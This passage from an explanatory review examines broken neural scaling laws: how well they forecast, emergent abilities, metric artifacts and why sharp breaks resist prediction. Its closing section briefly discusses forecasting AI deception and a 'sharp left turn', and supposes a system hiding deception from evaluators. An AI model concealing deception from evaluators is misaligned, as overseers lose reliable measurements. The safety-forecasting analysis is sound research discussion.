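The robot-model test by Zholus and colleagues, in which UNSL had mixed results, is closer to the problem developers face because it uses smaller models to forecast larger ones. On 33 measurements from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, BNSL's predictions were off by an average of 0.0010 for recordings of a real robot and 0.0018 in simulation, about half the average errors of a power law with a floor.

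The four-constant formula whose exponent changes gradually with compute did even better. Once its floor is subtracted, its curve on logarithmic axes is a parabola, which bends steadily rather than at a particular point. For these models, a gentle bend was apparently enough, and BNSL's two extra constants did not help. BNSL did well in simulation even though its fitted break was implausibly distant, so accuracy over a modest range is not evidence that a fitted break is real.

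### Predicting accuracy from loss

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used BNSL to predict a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss. For each task, the researchers fitted one curve to results from 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then applied this curve to other training runs, using each model's true future loss as the input. The test therefore measures whether the relation between loss and accuracy carries over from some models to others, whereas most of the original tests measured how well BNSL extends the curve of a single model.

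The main comparison was with a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from one level to another. The paper reports average errors for nine individual tasks and for MMLU, a large set of exam questions. BNSL was more accurate than the logistic curve on four of these ten and less accurate on six. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of a short text, BNSL was off by 2.9 percentage points and the logistic curve by 4.0. On the easier of two sets of science questions, BNSL was off by 6.5 points and the logistic curve by 5.0. On MMLU, BNSL was off by 4.0 points, slightly worse than always guessing the average accuracy of the earlier models.

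Both curves had errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. The extra flexibility of a break did not help, because two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. The neural network that the researchers proposed was more accurate than BNSL on nine of the ten, but it had the advantage of being given the accuracies from the first 20 per cent of each new run, which neither curve had. BNSL, in turn, was given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict first.

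### Describing known curves

Other researchers have used BNSL to describe curves they already had, which is easier than extrapolating. Mircea and colleagues, whose measurements of training slowdowns appear above, still found the original fitting procedure unstable because their loss fluctuated from step to step. Irina Rish is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the problem.

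They changed the fitting method by setting the floor a to zero, fitting the logarithm of the loss directly, and estimating starting values from the slopes on either side of the expected break instead of running a grid search. They also smoothed the loss by averaging over a window that lengthened during training, and picked points evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis so that the many late steps would not dominate the fit.

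With these changes, the reported fitting errors for eight models were between 0.008 and 0.015. Most of the constants had an uncertainty of around 1 per cent, but the width of the break was much less certain, at 0.20 ± 0.03 (15 per cent) for the smallest model. Noise of this kind may also have contributed to BNSL's poor results on ColPret, though Lee and colleagues did not try these changes.

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used a broken power law to study how much data a network needs to predict the optical properties of metals. They calculated how 201,361 metallic compounds respond to light and trained networks on seven subsets of 2,500 to 160,000 compounds. They compared formulas with a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants. A power law with one break scored best for scaling with the amount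 of data, and a power law with a floor scored best for scaling with the number of parameters.

The break came at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 compounds, depending on the network. In one network the exponent rose from 0.15 to 0.42, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 10 per cent before the break and 25 per cent after it. A laboratory with only 20,000 compounds would have seriously underestimated the value of collecting more. However, the criterion uses only points included in the fit, so it supports a break within the measured range but does not test how well the formula forecasts.

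Großmann and colleagues also found that the break depended on the size of the network. In networks with about 1 million parameters, the error followed a plain power law as the data grew. In smaller networks, the error levelled off at around 40,000 compounds, and the steepening appeared only in networks with more than about 1 million parameters.

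## Sharp breaks and the prediction of emergent abilities

Großmann and colleagues found the steepening within the range they had measured. Safety researchers worry more about changes beyond that range, in models that nobody has trained yet. Much of that worry is about emergent abilities, a term that Caballero and colleagues use far more broadly than most.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above that level. On arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter model did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities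 by extrapolating from the smaller models.

A long flat stretch can also mislead people into thinking that scale will never help. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected a flaw in its architecture or training method. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing, without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

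Caballero and colleagues instead call a curve emergent if it has at least one break, and they note that nearly every plot in their paper qualifies. The abrupt slowdown in training that Mircea and colleagues measured also qualifies, although a slowdown is not a new ability. So does M2, the power law with a floor, when written in its one-break form. Under this definition, extrapolating an emergent curve may only mean extending a gently bent line, which is very different from predicting an ability that no existing model has. Caballero and colleagues do single out an extreme group with a sharp break and a large change in slope. These are the curves that resemble the examples of Wei and colleagues.

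### Jumps that come from the metric

Some of the sharpness may come from how researchers score their models, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is p^5.

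| Chance of getting each digit right | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the weakest of these models would most likely score zero, and its developers might conclude that it couldn't add at all.

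Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per digit follows a plain power law in the number of parameters, N. The accuracy on an answer of L digits is then

accuracy = exp(−L·(N/k)^(−α)),

where k and α are positive constants. The error rate, 1 minus accuracy, is flat near 1 for small N and later falls with a slope of −α on logarithmic axes. A loss curve with no break therefore produces an error curve with one.

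"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested on the GPT-3 family whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. On four-digit addition, accuracy jumped in the larger models, but the number of corrections needed to fix each answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

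Some jumps remain even under a smoother metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested language models saved at different stages of training. On two sets of exam questions, they measured the probability each model gave to the right answer and the squared error of its probabilities. Both improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, as accuracy did.

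A smooth metric is also not enough to predict at what scale an ability will jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved among small models whose scores were still near random, but could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. A forecaster also needs to know how the smooth metric relates to the ability. For the five-digit answer that relation is p^5, but for most tasks nobody knows it in advance.

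### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues came closest to forecasting a sudden ability in their experiment on four-digit addition. Their transformer had only one block, the unit that larger transformers stack dozens of times. Results varied between runs, so each point on their curve is the average of more than 1,000 runs with different random seeds. Each run took up to two hours on one graphics processor, so one point could require about 2,000 hours of computing.

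The error starts to fall much more steeply at a break near 415 examples. BNSL extrapolated the curve accurately only when the fitted points reached at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the position of the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the accurate predictions extended to at most 1.4 times the largest size used for fitting. BNSL did extrapolate a curve that M1, M2 and M3 can't represent, but the data used for fitting already included part of the steep improvement.

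To test whether noise was the obstacle, Caballero and colleagues tried again with noise-free points generated from the fitted curve. They still needed points up to about 415 examples, almost exactly at the break.

Caballero et al. draw three conclusions about extrapolating curves with sharp breaks. If a break is sharp enough, the fitted points must reach a certain minimum scale, and averaging more training runs does not remove this requirement. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the fitted points, no current method can extrapolate past it. When the largest fitted points are well past a sharp break, the points before the break are often useless for predicting the rest of the curve.

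The last conclusion means that a BNSL forecast is often fairly simple to make. In an exchange collected in *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, Lukas Finnveden described the method, to a first approximation, as finding the last straight segment on logarithmic axes and extending it. He acknowledged that this leaves out gradual changes of slope. He also suggested that language models' rate of improvement near random guessing may be of little use in predicting how fast they later approach a perfect score.

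The experiment also differs from the well-known case of GPT-3, which learned to add as a by-product of training on general text. The small transformer here was trained only on addition. Caballero and colleagues knew which ability to measure and could measure it at every scale. Wei and colleagues point out that developers probably don't know the full range of tasks their models can perform, and a scaling law can't forecast performance on a task that nobody has measured.

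### The signal before a break

The algebra of the formula explains why the fit needs points so close to the break. Take a curve with a floor of zero and one break. Well below the break, the factor that the break contributes is approximately

1 − c1·f1·(x/d1)^(1/f1).

The curve therefore departs from its original straight line by a fraction of about c1·f1·(x/d1)^(1/f1). This departure is the only advance sign of the break, and it is extremely small when the break is sharp, because the width f1 appears in the exponent. In the earlier example with c1 = 0.5 and d1 = 1,000, the departure at x = 100 is about 5 per cent if f1 = 1, but only about 5 parts in a trillion if f1 = 0.1.

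The table gives the exact departures for the same curve. Its last column shows how many runs a researcher would have to average to make the remaining noise as small as the signal, if single training runs vary by 10 per cent.

| x | Departure if f1 = 1 | Departure if f1 = 0.1 | Runs needed if f1 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 0.0000000005% | 400 billion billion |
| 500 | 18% | 0.005% | about 4 million |
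| 800 | 25% | 0.5% | about 400 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 3.4% | about 9 |

About five runs would be enough for the wide break even at x = 100, but the sharp break would need impractically many until x is close to it. Noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so a signal one-tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many runs.

Detecting the departure is still not enough to predict the rest of the curve. A break with c1 = 1, d1 = 2,000 and f1 = 1 produces a curve that differs from the one for the wide break in the table by only about 0.1 per cent at x = 100, because doubling both the distance and the size of the break leaves the early signal almost unchanged. At x = 100,000, one curve has an error of 0.10 and the other 0.02, so a researcher who was confident that a break was coming could still be wrong about the outcome by a factor of five.

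The minimum of about 415 examples in the noiseless simulation depends partly on the fitting software. In exact arithmetic, a handful of perfect measurements from anywhere on the curve would generally determine all its constants, however sharp the break. But computers round numbers, and fitting software stops when further changes make too little difference, so a better fitting method might lower the minimum somewhat. In real training runs, noise would hide the signal long before rounding mattered.

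A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the same problem in November 2022, under a post with highlights from an interview with Caballero. The commenter wondered whether the paper was using many words to say very little, since the formula worked within regimes that researchers had already observed but gave no way to determine when the next break would occur. Caballero replied that the formula could determine this if the next break was wide enough, though it would take a very large number of seeds. He conceded that it could not if the break was sharp enough.

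A note to the post contains a stronger claim, that prediction from before an extremely sharp break is "basically intractable" because of the cost. Another includes the admission that the need for enough training runs made the work purely theoretical for large language models at that time. The commenter was right about sharp breaks, which most resemble emergent abilities. Caballero's reply is correct for wide breaks, but it understates how hard it is to predict where even a wide break will lead.

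### Irregular tasks and other forecasting methods

How much this matters in practice depends on how often tasks behave irregularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. They checked whether performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss, such as taking its exponential. It did on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

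Lourie and colleagues did not fit BNSL, so 39 per cent is not an estimate of its success rate. BNSL can represent a jump or a change of direction, which a straight line can't. But small-scale results still don't show what happens beyond a break, a difficulty for which Lourie and colleagues cite Caballero and colleagues. Nor can any smooth curve forecast performance on a task whose results fluctuate without a trend.

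The shape of a curve can also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance changed direction in one group's models but improved smoothly in another's. The groups used different architectures and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices. A break fitted to one group's results may therefore be absent from another's, even on a test with the same name. The analysis covered only two existing collections of models, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere.

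Other researchers have tried to obtain information that the performance curve lacks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. It measured how the point at which the ability appeared shifted with the amount of extra training, then extrapolated back to models given only a few examples in the prompt. This method produces the ability early instead of looking for weak signs of it in ordinary results, but the forecaster still has to know which task to train on.

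*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used a change inside the network to predict when a model would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Before a transformer can do this, one of its components usually learns to attend to the previous item in the sequence. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the time at which the earlier component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned it, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training run.

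A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The gradual improvement in copying before the jump was essentially unrelated to when the jump occurred. These results fit the algebra above, in which performance before a sharp break contains almost no usable signal, and suggest that internal measurements can provide a usable signal.

Howe then set the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The forecast interval contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs that Howe had designed to need the earlier component but make induction impossible. Howe removed those false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying. The length of the warning also changed by a factor of about 2.3 when Howe altered the learning rate or batch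 size (the number of examples per training step), and Howe replaced the fixed rule with a proportional one.

This is better evidence of advance warning than the addition experiment, because the forecasts came before the jump and Howe scored them against runs in which the ability never appeared. However, the forecasts predict when an ability will appear within one training run, not how large a model must be to acquire it. Howe also limits the claim to small models and to abilities with a known internal precursor, which the forecasts require.

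Forecasting across model sizes remains unsolved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists predicting an emergence threshold from small-scale results and internal variables as an open problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in ability are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

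There has been more progress on the narrower problem of choosing the better of two training datasets, which doesn't require locating a break. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project called DataDecide, which used small models to make this choice for large ones. With smooth metrics based on the probabilities that models give to answers, DataDecide reached more than 80 per cent predictability on five well-known benchmarks, using 0.01 per cent of the large models' compute.

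### Forecasting dangerous behaviour

In their ethics statement, Caballero and colleagues say they hope BNSL will help to forecast new capabilities, such as reasoning, and new behaviours, such as deception, and so prevent unpleasant surprises. The LessWrong post also discussed predicting a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's term for a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the training that kept it safe does not. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities.

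If such a turn came as a sharp break, BNSL could hardly predict it from data gathered at a safe distance. The interviewer asked Caballero whether a developer gathering data closer to the break might create the deceptive system the forecast was meant to prevent. Caballero found this plausible but replied that the change becomes dramatic only after the break, and that with enough seeds the developer doesn't need points from the steepest part of the curve.

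His own experiment is less reassuring, because even with more than 1,000 seeds per point, the addition forecast still needed data from well past the break. Only the noiseless simulation could be forecast from data that ended near the break. Training a large language model a thousand times at that scale would be unaffordable, and each run could produce the dangerous behaviour.

BNSL may be more useful for safety measures that gradually change direction. In the interview, Caballero gave the examples of interpretability and controllability, which he expected to improve until systems exceeded human comprehension and then get worse. Suppose a measure of uncontrollability falls with a slope of −0.3 and later rises with a slope of 0.2. If it follows the sum-of-power-laws rule, the break has a width of 2. At a tenth of the scale of the break, the measure would already be 32 per cent above its old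 trend, which a modest number of runs could detect. Nobody has shown that real measures of controllability behave this way. The forecast would also need a reliable test, since a system that hid its deception from evaluators would score better than it should.

Caballero and colleagues also considered whether publishing the formula could do harm, since better forecasts might speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. They countered that safety researchers can use the same formula to find out which of their methods will keep working at larger scales. The risk seems modest, because OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without this formula, using M2.

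The number of runs needed near a sharp break supports their other concern, that universities would forecast less accurately than organizations with more computing power. A company could do hundreds of runs near a suspected break in a small model, while an outside group checking its forecast might have to rely on the few results the company chose to publish.
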